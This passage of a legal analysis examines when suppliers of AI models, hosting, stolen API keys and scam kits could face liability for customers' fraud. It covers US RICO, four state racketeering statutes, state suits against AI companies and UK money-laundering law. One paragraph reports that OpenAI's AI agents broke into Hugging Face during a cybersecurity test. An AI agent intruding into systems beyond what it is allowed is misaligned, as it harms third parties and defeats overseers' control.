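Fraud and theft victims have used RICO against cryptocurrency exchanges, with little success. Law360's *Judge Adopts Recommendation To Dismiss 'Pig Butchering' Complaint Against Binance* (2025) describes a suit in Massachusetts over scams in which fraudsters gain a victim's trust before proposing an investment. At least one plaintiff had lost more than $2.7 million. The judge dismissed the suit, partly because the plaintiffs hadn't connected their stolen cryptocurrency to the money laundering they alleged. The teacher could easily have the same problem. It wouldn't be enough for her to show that scammers often use a supplier's model and that she was scammed.

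In January 2026, a New York judge dismissed racketeering claims against KuCoin, an exchange where stolen assets had allegedly ended up, according to Bloomberg Law's *KuCoin, Chainalysis Shake Off RICO, Theft Suit Over Crypto Hack* (2026). The judge also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims against Chainalysis, a tracing company. In March, another New York judge dismissed state-law claims against the creator of a decentralized exchange on which unidentified sellers had traded "scam tokens", according to Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses 'Scam Token' State Law Claims Against Creators*.

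The Madoff investor's claim against JPMorgan Chase failed too. Victims of scam ads on social media seem to have avoided RICO. The plaintiffs in *Bouck* relied on state law. According to The Next Web (2026), the amended complaint in *Suddeth* combines state-law claims with one for false endorsement or advertising under the federal Lanham Act.

As of early December 2026, no fraud victim appears to have brought a RICO suit against an AI company over a scammer's use of its model. Elon Musk brought racketeering claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, but those concerned OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. A federal judge rejected an amended version of the claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI, Microsoft Beat Musk's RICO Claims In For-Profit Fight*.

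### Which supplier the teacher could sue

The teacher would have a plausible conspiracy claim against the Telegram seller if the seller had sold her scammers their software and she could show that the seller knowingly helped them. Section 230 would do little to protect a seller who wrote the scam's chat scripts. But she would have to find the seller first, because she could collect very little on a $240,000 default judgment against someone known only by a Telegram username.

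The reseller may be easier to find through its payment accounts. However, its clearest crime is selling stolen keys, and *Hemi* makes it hard for a fraud victim to recover damages for that crime.

Besides its defense to conspiracy, the host has a good Section 230 argument, because its customer supplied the scam material and the host only stored or ran it. The 40 abuse reports might prove knowledge for a state-law claim of aiding fraud, but courts have long held that a service doesn't lose Section 230's protection just because someone told it about unlawful content. She would do better to look for something the host itself did, such as helping the customer dodge complaints.

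The developer is the supplier most likely to be able to pay, but probably the hardest to sue successfully under RICO. If a court followed *Bouck*, the developer might lose its Section 230 defense for text its model generated. The teacher would still have to prove that the developer agreed to help the scammers, and taking a month to close their account is not an agreement.

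## State racketeering statutes

Georgia's racketeering statute is broader than the federal one, and New York's is narrower. Florida's is close to the federal model but adds civil powers for state officials, while California's is mainly a way to take criminals' profits.

| State | Enterprise | Pattern | Mental state | Private suit | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Not needed if the defendant gained money or property | Two related acts | That of the underlying crimes | Yes, triple damages | Prison, forfeiture, court orders |
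| Florida | Usually needed | Two related acts within five years | That of the underlying crimes | Yes, triple damages | Prison, forfeiture, court orders |
| New York | Needed, with an "ascertainable structure" | Three acts | Knowledge of the criminal enterprise and what it does, plus intent to take part | No | Prison, forfeiture |
| California | Not needed, but the crimes must be organized crime | Two related acts | That of the underlying crimes | No | Forfeiture |

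### Georgia and Florida

Section 16-14-4 of the Georgia Code has a provision on conducting an enterprise through racketeering, much like the federal one, and another on conspiracy. But subsection (a) also makes it illegal to acquire "personal property of any nature, including money" through a pattern of racketeering. The nearest federal provision covers only people who acquire an interest in an enterprise. Under subsection (a), someone who works alone and makes money from repeated listed crimes can be a racketeer, and the operation-or-management test doesn't apply.

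The pattern is also easier to prove. Georgia requires two related acts that aren't isolated incidents. Its definition doesn't mention continuity, the federal requirement that the crimes last a long time or threaten to go on, and the state's courts have generally declined to add it. However, the case notes in the Georgia Code's *Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations* (2025) include *Mills v. Fitzgerald* (1987), in which a federal judge in Georgia faulted the plaintiffs for not showing "continuity plus relationship". State courts don't have to follow that ruling.

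Georgia's list of predicate offenses includes theft and, unlike the federal list, ordinary computer crimes. In 2023, Fulton County prosecutors charged Donald Trump and 18 others with racketeering over attempts to overturn the 2020 election, and the acts they listed included computer theft and computer trespass. A Georgia prosecutor could therefore charge the use of stolen AI keys without arguing that a key is an "access device".

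Private plaintiffs can sue for triple damages in Georgia even if nobody has prosecuted the crimes, according to the Atlanta Injury Law Blog's *GA Supreme Court holds that RICO burden of proof is preponderance*. The Georgia Supreme Court rejected a line of decisions by the state's appeals court that had required stronger proof than in an ordinary civil case. Georgia courts still generally require a direct link between the racketeering and the injury, so a fraud victim suing over stolen keys would face much the same problem as under *Hemi*.

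Florida has a version of Georgia's subsection (a), but it covers only enterprises and real estate, so it does not reach a supplier that merely made money. For the main offense, prosecutors must prove an enterprise and at least two related crimes. Qualifying crimes include schemes to defraud, money laundering and credit card crimes, according to Fighter Law's *Racketeering in Orlando, FL*. The maximum sentence is 30 years, compared with the usual federal maximum of 20, according to Barnes Walker's *Racketeer Influenced Corrupt Organizations*.

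Florida's civil powers may matter more to an AI company. Under *Florida Statute 895.05* (2025), a court can forbid further violations and order a defendant to give up its interest in a business. Sammis Law Firm's *Florida's RICO Act* explains that since 2016, state agencies have also been able to sue for forfeiture of property and issue civil subpoenas that stay confidential for 120 days. During that time, the recipient may tell only its lawyer about the subpoena. A host could have to hand over a customer's records without warning the customer, which would help investigators even if the host had done nothing wrong.

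### New York and California

New York's racketeering offense is called enterprise corruption. Under the New York Penal Law, the accused must know that a criminal enterprise exists and what kind of activities it carries on, and must intentionally take part. The accused must also have committed, or been an accomplice to, at least three of the crimes in the pattern, and two of those must be felonies other than conspiracy.

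New York requires a criminal enterprise to have an "ascertainable structure" separate from the crimes themselves and to continue beyond individual incidents. Federal law is less strict, since the thieves in *Boyle* qualified as an enterprise without a leader or fixed roles. The difference decided a case that closely resembles the Telegram markets for scam tools. Vendors sold stolen credit card data online to buyers who used the payment services of a company called Western Express. A state appeals court allowed the enterprise corruption charge in 2011. New York's highest court threw it out the next year because the evidence showed many illegal deals but not an organization, even though the participants shared a marketplace and a payment service.

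According to The Rulebook's *Enterprise Corruption* (2020), a guide for criminal lawyers, New York's legislators chose these limits to keep minor offenders out of huge prosecutions with severe sentences. Rosenblum (2016) argued in the *Yale Law Journal* that state courts had misread the statute and removed many of the limits, and that the highest court's recent attempt to correct this was also flawed.

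California's law is the least like RICO, although *Criminal Profiteering* (Gorin, 2022) misleadingly describes it as functioning much like the federal statute. Section 186.1 of the California Penal Code states that the law's purpose is the forfeiture of profits from organized crime. Prosecutors file a forfeiture petition alongside certain criminal charges, as the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 160* (2015) explains. The state can therefore take the earnings of a kit vendor convicted of a listed crime, but the statute creates no new offense for which a supplier could be convicted.

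### The reseller and the host in two states

Suppose the invented reseller works alone and knowingly sells stolen keys every week, including some that belong to businesses in Atlanta. In Georgia, the sales could count as theft or computer crimes, and two of them could form a pattern. The reseller has also made money through that pattern. Together, these facts appear to satisfy subsection (a). The prosecutor doesn't have to show that any buyer used a key for fraud.

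If the stolen keys belonged to businesses in Manhattan instead, the reseller would probably not be guilty of enterprise corruption. It has no organization, and its buyers don't form one just by buying from the same reseller. New York could still prosecute the individual thefts. The result might change if the reseller had one partner who stole the keys and another who ran customer support, because those continuing roles would begin to look like a structure.

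The elements that protect the reseller in New York may not protect the host. The host's customer may well be an organized crew, and if an employee read the more detailed of the 40 abuse reports, the host probably knew what the crew did. But to be liable, the host must also be responsible for three crimes, and a supplier doesn't commit any by continuing to rent out servers on ordinary terms. To be the crew's accomplice, it would have to help intentionally.

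Georgia's provisions on enterprises and conspiracy would probably fail against the host too. A prosecutor might try subsection (a), which also covers acquiring money through the "proceeds" of racketeering. Read literally, that covers a host that accepts victims' money as rent. If a Georgia court agreed, the host would be a racketeer there but not in New York. Georgia's legislature has told courts to read the statute liberally, as Gable notes in *Crimes and Offenses Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations*. But a court would probably still reject the literal reading, because the phrase more naturally describes racketeers who buy things with their own proceeds, and the broader reading could also cover a scammer's landlord and grocer.

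Section 230 can block either state from bringing charges based on content that somebody else created, but it doesn't block federal prosecutors from doing so.

### What states have accused AI companies of

As of early December 2026, no state appears to have brought a racketeering claim against an AI company. States have relied mostly on consumer-protection law, in cases about harm to users or failures of control rather than fraud by customers.

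Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, alleging that its chatbots preyed on children and led them to self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first of its kind by a state. The claims rely on Kentucky's consumer-protection and data-protection acts, among other laws, according to the Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026).

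Florida has gone furthest. On April 21, 2026, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University, after prosecutors read the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) sets out an aiding-and-abetting theory under Florida law. Uthmeier said that ChatGPT would face murder charges "if ChatGPT were a person". Because it is not a person, prosecutors would need evidence about OpenAI's staff. They seem to recognize this, since they have subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on threats and on reporting crimes, its organizational charts and a list of employees who work on ChatGPT.

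A charge over one shooting wouldn't amount to racketeering, which requires a pattern of offenses. The theory would matter more in a fraud case, where two related scams could be predicate offenses if prosecutors could show that the supplier had intentionally aided both. Florida's investigation of OpenAI was still open in June, and the state doesn't appear to have charged the company since.

Uthmeier also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. His *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) has ten counts. Four allege violations of the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the other six allege negligence, gross negligence, two kinds of product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. None alleges racketeering, although Uthmeier claims in the complaint that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" mass shooters.

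Florida's choice makes sense because violations of the trade-practices act are much easier to prove than RICO violations. The act allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and "willful" includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. That standard is closer to negligence than to any of the mental states in RICO. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) reports that states often don't have to prove that particular people suffered losses, and that defendants find it hard to move such cases to federal court. OpenAI's case reached a federal judge, who sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

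Later that month, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the request. Such an order could change an AI company's business more than a fine would, and Florida sought it without having to allege racketeering.

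California sued OpenAI on November 16 after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity test. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants restitution, any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. California's organized-crime statute also covers profits, but the state would have had to bring a criminal charge before using it.

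The same approach would work against an AI supplier in a fraud case. If the hypothetical developer advertised that it closes scammers' accounts "immediately" but took a month to do it, a state could sue over the advertisement without proving that the developer wanted any scam to succeed.

### The dispute over state enforcement

Supporters of state enforcement argue that nobody else is doing the job. "Congress hasn't put basic protections in place, and we can't wait," said Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's attorney general and a leader of a bipartisan AI task force, quoted in Law360's *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*. *State Attorneys General Increase Investigations in Response to Perceived Federal Gaps* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, finds that attorneys general are expanding their work as federal agencies retreat from areas such as consumer finance. The argument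 is fairly persuasive for fraud, because victims live in every state and federal prosecutors can't take every case. But it supports state enforcement in general more than it supports racketeering charges.

Georgia's record is the best evidence for the objection that these laws are too broad and too easy to use politically. The legislature seems to have worried about this too. According to Gable, its 1997 amendment said the statute shouldn't be used against civil disobedience. But in 2023, the state charged 61 people with racketeering over protests against a police training center near Atlanta. The indictment treated small reimbursements for activists' supplies as steps in the conspiracy, which should worry anyone who supplies a group that includes criminals. A judge threw out the racketeering charges in 2025 because the attorney general hadn't obtained the governor's permission to bring them.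 A replacement prosecutor dropped the Trump case the same year.

The two cases show that prosecutors can use Georgia's statute in bitter political disputes, and that defendants can spend two years under a racketeering indictment that never leads to a trial. Neither shows that the statute would be unfair to an AI supplier that sold stolen keys, but a well-known AI company would be an attractive target for an elected attorney general. OpenAI has already complained that California singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). However, the suits so far don't follow party lines, since Republicans brought those in Kentucky and Florida and a Democrat brought California's.

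New York deals with the risk partly by telling prosecutors to use restraint. In its findings on enterprise corruption, the legislature wrote that even when the evidence fits the statute, the decision to charge is "essentially one of fairness". This safeguard depends on who the prosecutor is. The requirement to prove a structured organization and three crimes is more reliable, but it also excludes some suppliers who profit from crime without joining an organization.

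Companies also worry that states will impose conflicting duties. In its complaint, Florida asks a court to limit the data that OpenAI collects from children under 13 without their parents' consent, while a company that wants to catch scammers has reason to check every user's identity and keep their prompts. A company can usually satisfy both demands, for instance by keeping fraud records separate and deleting them on a schedule. Differences between the four racketeering statutes are less of a problem because none requires a supplier to do something that another forbids, and a reseller that stops selling stolen keys, for example, complies with all of them.

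## When accepting a fraudster's payment is money laundering

A supplier that never meant to help a fraudster can still commit a money-laundering offense under POCA, because those offenses depend on what it did with the fraudster's money. The US laws on racketeering and on aiding fraud depend mainly on the help it gave.

### What makes money criminal property

The laundering offenses all concern criminal property, which section 340 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* (2002) defines in two parts. The first requires the property to be somebody's benefit from crime or to represent that benefit, even partly or indirectly. If a scammer takes £5,000 from a pensioner, buys cryptocurrency with it, and later sells some of it to pay a £400 hosting bill, the £400 still represents the money taken from the pensioner.

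Under the second part, the accused must know or suspect that the money came from crime. The same £400 can therefore be criminal property when the scammer holds it but not when it is held by a host that suspects nothing. The money must also actually have come from crime, so someone whose suspicions turn out to be wrong commits no offense, as the UK Supreme Court explained in *R v GH* (2015).

The definition of suspicion comes from the Court of Appeal's decision in *R v Da Silva* (2006). Hilda Da Silva's husband managed coffee bars at King's Cross station in London and claimed wages for people who didn't work there. The wages went into her bank accounts. The trial judge told the jury that any "inkling or fleeting thought" that the money might be criminal would be enough to convict her.

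The appeal judges thought this set the bar slightly too low. They held that the accused must see a "more than fanciful" possibility of crime, so a vague feeling of unease isn't enough, but the suspicion doesn't have to be clear or firmly grounded. They upheld Da Silva's conviction anyway, because the error was technical and the case against her was good. They were interpreting the offense that section 328 of POCA replaced, but lawyers now use the same definition for POCA.

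Da Silva's lawyer had also argued that a suspicion should count only if there were reasonable grounds for it. The judges rejected this because Parliament had included "reasonable grounds" in a neighboring offense but not in this one. They left open the possibility that a person who suspects something, thinks it over and honestly dismisses the idea would not be guilty. An AI company's reviewer who looks into a complaint and honestly concludes that the customer is a real toll company would have a good argument that the suspicion had gone, even if the conclusion was wrong.

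### The three offenses

*Part 7 Money Laundering* of POCA contains three main offenses:

- Section 327 covers concealing, disguising, converting or transferring criminal property, or taking it out of England and Wales, Scotland or Northern Ireland.
- Section 328 covers entering into an arrangement, or becoming concerned in one, that the accused knows or suspects helps somebody else to acquire, keep, use or control criminal property.
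- Section 329 covers acquiring, using or possessing criminal property.

These offenses overlap a good deal. A host that receives a stolen £400 acquires and possesses it, then transfers it when using it to pay a bill. The CPS, the prosecution service for England and Wales, treats several acts under section 327 involving the same property as a single offense. The overlap matters mainly because, of the three sections, only section 329 exempts people who gave fair value for the money.

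### Supplying the tool and taking the fee

In *R v GH*, a man known as H opened two bank accounts shortly before a fraudster launched a website selling car insurance that didn't exist. Victims paid £594,143 into the accounts over the next few months. Prosecutors charged H under section 328. He argued that no criminal property had existed when he agreed to help, and the trial judge threw out the charge. The Court of Appeal agreed with the result.

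The Supreme Court ruled that H did have a case to answer. It held that money must already be criminal because of conduct separate from the alleged laundering. The victims' money was clean until they paid it, so H hadn't helped anyone to acquire criminal property. But once the fraudster had obtained it by deception, it was criminal, and H's accounts then helped the fraudster to keep it. It made no difference that H had opened the accounts before the first victim paid.

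AI suppliers mostly contribute before the victim pays, when the money is still clean. A cloned voice, for example, helps a scammer get the victim to pay. The Court of Appeal quashed the section 328 conviction of a man who had arranged false mortgage applications. It found "a material distinction" between helping someone acquire property by a crime and helping someone acquire property that was already criminal, and the UK Supreme Court later approved the ruling. Supplying a model is therefore hard to charge under section 328, even if the supplier knows exactly what the customer plans to do with it. Prosecutors would have to use the UK's fraud offenses instead.

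*Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, a wiki page by the British digital-rights organization Open Rights Group, raises the argument that a web host commits the section 328 offense once someone tells it that criminals are using its servers. After *R v GH*, that argument seems wrong for a server that only displays a fake bank page. It is more plausible for a server that runs the criminals' cryptocurrency wallets, because running the wallets helps them control money they already have.

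Scammers also use some AI tools to handle victims' money. A seller who supplies face-swap software so that a crew can pass a bank's identity check and open accounts for victims' payments is in a position fairly close to H's.

The supplier's fee fits the offenses more easily. By the time a crew pays its third monthly bill, the money probably comes from victims. Deceiving those victims made the money criminal, and that deception is separate from the supplier's act of taking payment. But if the crew's members pay the first bill from their wages, that money is clean, and using it to buy something for a crime doesn't make it criminal. The Court of Appeal had reached the same conclusion in an earlier case about cash paid for smuggled cigarettes, which the Supreme Court relied on.

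Payment with a stolen card is an in-between case, because the money becomes the proceeds of crime only through the payment. A prosecutor would probably have to charge the supplier with keeping or spending the money rather than acquiring it.

### Why giving fair value rarely protects an AI supplier

Shops and plumbers sometimes take money from people they suspect of crime. Section 329 of POCA exempts anyone who acquired, used or possessed criminal property for "adequate consideration", meaning they gave something of roughly equal value for it. In *R v Davis* (2008), the defendant said that £82,000 traced to a forged check had settled a gambling debt. The trial judge told the jury that the prosecution had to disprove this, and the Court of Appeal found nothing wrong with that direction.

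A host that charges everybody £400 a month for the same server gives fair value. Under section 329(3)(c), however, goods or services don't count as consideration if the provider knows or suspects that they "may help another to carry out criminal conduct". A host that rents a server to a scammer therefore loses the exemption once it suspects the server is for fraud, whereas a plumber who mends the scammer's sink keeps it.

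The supplier must therefore suspect both that the money comes from crime and that the service may help someone commit a crime. For an AI supplier, one complaint will often raise both suspicions. In their paper *R. (World Uyghur Congress) v NCA*, Hodivala and Mathur (2025) point out that the courts haven't settled how far section 329(3)(c) goes, and ask whether it covers a bank that serves a manufacturer it suspects of using forced labor. The section much more clearly covers a model that writes scam messages, because the model contributes directly to the fraud.

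Even suppliers that keep the exemption get less protection from it than lawyers once thought. The World Uyghur Congress, a campaign group, asked the National Crime Agency (NCA) to investigate British imports of cotton from China's Xinjiang region, where there is growing evidence of forced labor. The NCA refused, partly because it thought somebody in the supply chain had probably paid a fair price, after which the cotton would no longer be criminal property.

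The Court of Appeal held in June 2024 that this was wrong in law and told the NCA to reconsider, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Court of Appeal finds the National Crime Agency's refusal to investigate* (2024). The exemption protects only the person who gave fair value, and only from liability under section 329. The property remains criminal property, and the exemption is no defense under sections 327 and 328. Burrell, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *English Court of Appeal upends "adequate consideration" exemption*, call the decision the leading case on the subject and note that the NCA didn't appeal.

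Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for someone who does honest work for a suspect fee and then spends it. Slaughter and May's *Money Laundering* (2024) gives the example of a barrister defending an alleged drug lord. Receiving the fee is exempt, but the barrister then risks committing the section 327 offense by spending any of it, even on a taxi or a coffee. McCluskey and Marwaha (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, argue that paying a firm's ordinary overheads is "use" of the money, which section 329 exempts, and that section 327 is aimed at people who pass criminal property on. They also think prosecution over such spending is very unlikely.

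Slaughter and May seem to have the stronger legal argument, because paying a taxi driver does transfer money to the driver. McCluskey and Marwaha are probably right about what prosecutors would do. But neither view would much help an AI supplier that suspected its customer of fraud, because both assume an exemption that the supplier would already have lost.

### A British host and a £400 fee

Suppose the invented host is in Leeds and the customer with 40 abuse reports is a scam crew that pays it £400 on the first of each month. Assume all the payments come from victims' money. Assume also that an employee's suspicion counts as the company's, though whether it does is a separate question in UK law.

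| Date in 2026 | What happens | Possible offense |
|---|---|---|
| April 1 | The host takes £400 and suspects nothing | None |
| April 14 | An employee reads a bank's report that names two victims, and thinks it may well be true | None yet |
| May 1 | The host takes the next £400 | Acquiring (section 329), and possibly an arrangement (section 328) |
| May 2 to 7 | The money sits in the host's account | Possessing (section 329) |
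| May 8 | The host spends it on electricity | Using (section 329) and transferring (section 327) |
| May 20 | The host pays a data center in Ireland from what is left | The same, plus removing money from the country (section 327) |

The section 328 entry for May 1 is uncertain. By accepting the payment, the host arguably helps the crew use criminal property, since buying hosting with the money is a use of it. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, warned in its *Practice note on Rex (on the application of World Uyghur Congress)* (2024) that merely receiving suspect fees could be an offense under section 327 or 328. Its *Updated Practice note* (2025) omits that warning and mentions only what a barrister does with the money afterwards. Barristers can also rely on a 2005 ruling that section 328 doesn't cover the ordinary conduct of litigation, but hosts have no comparable ruling.

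The law is also unclear on whatever remains of April's payment. The Bar Council says that people who receive criminal funds without notice of their origin receive them clean, which would protect the host. But POCA has a disclosure procedure for people who become suspicious partway through an act they began innocently, so innocent possession can apparently become an offense. A cautious host would include any leftover money in its disclosure.

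The prosecutor would also have to show that the electricity payment on May 8 included some of the crew's money. That could be difficult if the host's bank account also held £60,000 from honest customers. Since January 2024, some firms in the regulated sector, such as banks, have been able to treat suspect money as remaining in a customer's account as long as the balance doesn't fall below the suspect amount. The host doesn't have that protection, so its position is less certain.

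The May 1 payment is the best one to charge because the host had read a detailed report, accepted the money anyway and can't claim to have given consideration for it. It doesn't matter that the host rented out the same server on the same terms as before, though that would be a strong defense to aiding and abetting in the United States.

### What the other suppliers' money is

The Telegram seller would have little defense in the UK, because it suspects every subscriber of fraud and sells something plainly meant to help them commit it. But it would be difficult to prove that a particular $200 came from victims. A subscriber who has spent six months doing nothing but running scams has probably paid from the proceeds, but a new one may not have earned anything from scams yet.

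The source of the customers' money matters less for the reseller if it sells stolen keys, because its income is then a benefit from its own crime, and POCA's offenses cover people who launder their own proceeds. Even an honest customer's payment becomes criminal property once the reseller has it. Selling the key wouldn't itself be laundering, because the money must become criminal property through conduct separate from the laundering, but spending the income could be. The UK Supreme Court discouraged prosecutors from adding such laundering charges without a good reason, such as difficulty proving the original crime.

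If the developer's reviewer confirmed on day 2 that an account belonged to a scammer, any part of the business that receives the next subscription payment in the UK could face a money laundering charge. Under POCA, prosecutors would only need one payment after day 2 that came from the proceeds of crime. If the customer had paid for a year in advance before anyone complained, there might be no later payment on which to base a charge. In the United States, even if the developer took a month to act, prosecutors would still need evidence that it wanted the scam to succeed.

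### Asking for consent

A supplier can protect itself by making an authorized disclosure under section 338 of POCA. In practice, it sends the NCA a suspicious activity report describing what it wants to do and asks for consent, known as a "defence against money laundering". If it gets consent before acting, it doesn't commit any of the three offenses by doing what it described.

Under section 335 of POCA, the authorities have seven working days to refuse consent. If they don't reply, the law treats them as having consented. Suppose the Leeds host makes its disclosure on Monday, June 1, before taking that month's fee. It can accept the £400 after June 10 if it has heard nothing. If the NCA refuses on June 10, the host must wait another 31 days, through July 10, and a court can extend the wait. After that, the law treats the host as having consent unless a court has intervened.

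Reporting the May payment late would protect the host only if it had a reasonable excuse for not reporting it earlier, acted on its own initiative and reported as soon as it practicably could. A host that made its first disclosure after the police arrived would presumably fail at least one of these conditions. Someone who intended to make a disclosure but had a reasonable excuse for not making one also has a defense.

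The supplier must decide how much its request for consent should cover. Burrell and colleagues explain that a company can make a new request for each step or ask for consent to everything it plans to do with the money, though the NCA may reject the broader request as too vague. For a £400 fee, the staff time spent on separate requests could easily cost more than the fee.

Consent also covers only the acts that sections 327 to 329 prohibit. It doesn't authorize the host to help with the fraud, and it would be no defense to a charge under the UK's fraud laws. The main benefit is that the host can report its suspicion without breaching confidentiality, and nobody can successfully sue it over a disclosure made in good faith.

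The host should also be careful about what it tells the customer. A supplier trying to withdraw from a conspiracy in the United States has good reason to close the account and say why. In the UK, explaining this to the customer might prejudice an investigation, which can be an offense. A host that has made a disclosure would be wise to take legal advice before sending the customer more than a standard notice.

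### Why suppliers have no duty to report

Under section 330 of POCA, people working in the regulated sector commit an offense if they fail to report suspected money laundering. Reasonable grounds for suspicion are enough, so a bank employee who carelessly misses obvious signs can be guilty without suspecting anything. Schedule 9 lists the businesses in the regulated sector, which are mainly banks and other financial firms, plus accountants and lawyers doing certain kinds of work.

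Selling access to a model or renting out a server isn't on that list. Parliament wrote POCA partly to carry out a European directive on keeping launderers out of the financial system, so the reporting duties fall mainly on businesses that handle or advise on other people's money. AI suppliers, like phone companies, take payment for their own services. The money-laundering rules don't require them to check customers' identities, and suppliers commit no offense under section 330 by failing to report a suspicious customer.

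But the three main laundering offenses apply to everyone. A supplier outside the regulated sector also cannot use the exemptions Parliament created for regulated firms, including one that lets banks and payment companies process criminal property worth less than a set threshold when operating a customer's account. If the £400 was below that threshold, the host's bank could move it without committing an offense, even though the host might be committing one by accepting it.

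A supplier can still report voluntarily. POCA's explanatory notes say that the law protects people in any trade or profession who pass information about money laundering to the authorities, even if they had no duty to. The supplier's bank does have reporting duties, so it may report a host that ignores abuse reports.

### Scammers and suppliers abroad

Under POCA, conduct abroad counts as criminal conduct if it would have been a crime in any part of the UK. A scam crew in Cambodia that defrauds Australians and pays the Leeds host is therefore paying with criminal property. An exception applies if the supplier knows, or reasonably believes, that the conduct took place in a particular foreign country where it was lawful, but this will rarely help because fraud is illegal almost everywhere.

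Money-laundering law can reach a supplier abroad, though less easily. *Additional chapter money laundering*, an online supplement to an Oxford criminal-law textbook, explains that POCA's definition of money laundering includes acts abroad that would be laundering offenses if done in the UK. In *R v Rogers* (2014), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man in Spain who had received British fraud victims' money in a Spanish account. The judges emphasized that much of the underlying crime had taken place in England.

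That reasoning would also apply to a foreign Telegram seller whose customers defraud people in Manchester, if the police could identify and arrest the seller. It applies less well to an American developer who takes a fee in California from a scammer in Cambodia whose victims are Australian. But if the developer bills its customers through a UK subsidiary, the subsidiary receives the money in the UK, which largely resolves the geographical problem.

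### American law requires knowledge

The United States has two main money-laundering offenses, in sections 1956 and 1957 of Title 18. Both require knowledge, which includes willful blindness but not mere suspicion.

The most common version of section 1956 covers financial transactions with the proceeds of listed crimes, including wire fraud. The accused must know that the money came from some kind of felony. They must also have a second state of mind, usually an intent to promote the crime or knowledge that the transaction is meant to hide where the money came from. A scammer who pays for next month's AI access with victims' money probably intends to promote the fraud, but a host that only wants to be paid does not. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

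Section 1957 is more dangerous for a legitimate company. It covers any transaction of more than $10,000 in criminal proceeds that passes through a bank or other financial institution. The accused must know that the money came from crime, and it must in fact have come from one of the listed crimes, but the accused needn't intend to help anyone or hide anything. The maximum sentence is ten years. Giving fair value in return for the money is no defense, except that the section exempts payments a criminal defendant needs to make for legal representation.

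The $10,000 threshold protects suppliers from liability over small customers. A US host that takes $500 a month from a known scammer never reaches it. POCA sets no minimum for the host, so even a £5 fee could be criminal property.

Section 1957 matters more for large accounts, such as that of the customer who an employee noted was "probably a romance scam" but was spending $40,000 a month and should be left alone. Prosecutors would have to prove that the money came from victims and show knowledge or willful blindness about its source, but they wouldn't need to prove that the employee intended to aid the fraud. Two such payments could also count as two RICO predicate offenses, though prosecutors would still have to prove the other parts of a racketeering case.

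### Is suspicion too low a bar for mass-market services?

Suppose a developer has a million British customers paying £20 a month and believes that 1 in 200 is a fraudster. It therefore believes that about 5,000 fraudsters pay it £100,000 a month in total. If thinking that a payment might be criminal is enough for money laundering, the developer could seem to be committing the offence every day.

A general belief about the customer base isn't enough, because POCA's definition requires suspicion about the property in question. Flagged accounts are more troubling. If reviewers have found that only 2% of flags are right, a US prosecutor could do almost nothing with an unconfirmed flag. But under *Da Silva*, an employee who opens one and thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance of fraud may already suspect it. The possibility of fraud need only be "more than fanciful". The judges put no number on that,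 and 2% arguably meets it.

The law firm Slaughter and May objects that such a low bar gives companies a reason not to look for problems. A company that investigates may learn something that makes its next transaction a crime, a risk it avoids by staying ignorant. The firm was writing about supply chains, but the objection also applies to an AI company deciding how many fraud reviewers to hire.

People who deliberately avoid checking usually do so because they already suspect something, and under POCA suspicion is enough. Hodivala and Mathur add that turning a blind eye doesn't protect a company from civil proceedings to recover the money. They also describe campaigners sending companies' senior managers detailed dossiers about forced labor, which may give the managers the required suspicion whether they want it or not. A bank or a victims' group could send a similar dossier to a host, which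 would then take a risk by accepting the next month's fee. None of this catches a company that set up its systems years ago so that no employee would ever see a complaint, so the objection is only partly answered.

In *Da Silva*, the judges answered the fear of unfair convictions by saying that prosecutors were unlikely to charge someone who had no reasonable grounds for suspicion, and that a jury was extremely unlikely to find that such a person had suspected anything. That is reassuring for individuals, but a company's lawyers can't easily advise it to rely on prosecutors' restraint. The Supreme Court took the burden on businesses more seriously in *R v GH*. It limited the offenses to money that is already criminal, partly because banks would otherwise have to report what customers might do with clean money.

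Disclosing thousands of weak flags to the NCA isn't realistic. If only 2% of flags were right, a developer with 1,000 flags a week would send the agency about 980 reports on innocent people, and Slaughter and May say the system reportedly struggles with its current volume.

The better reply is that an AI supplier can usually stop taking the money. A bank may be holding the savings of a customer it suspects, and it can't simply hand them back, but a host can suspend the account and refuse the next £400 at little cost to itself. Suspending accounts works well when somebody has confirmed the fraud or read a convincing complaint, but badly when an account has only been weakly flagged. Closing every account with a 1 in 50 chance of fraud would cut off 49 honest customers for each scammer.

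So the objection is sound for low-confidence flags, but unpersuasive for the host that read the bank's report and took the May payment anyway. Parliament could deal with much of the problem by giving suppliers a small-payment exemption like the one it gave banks, as long as the exemption excluded accounts already confirmed as fraudulent.

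## US prosecutions of services that equipped criminals

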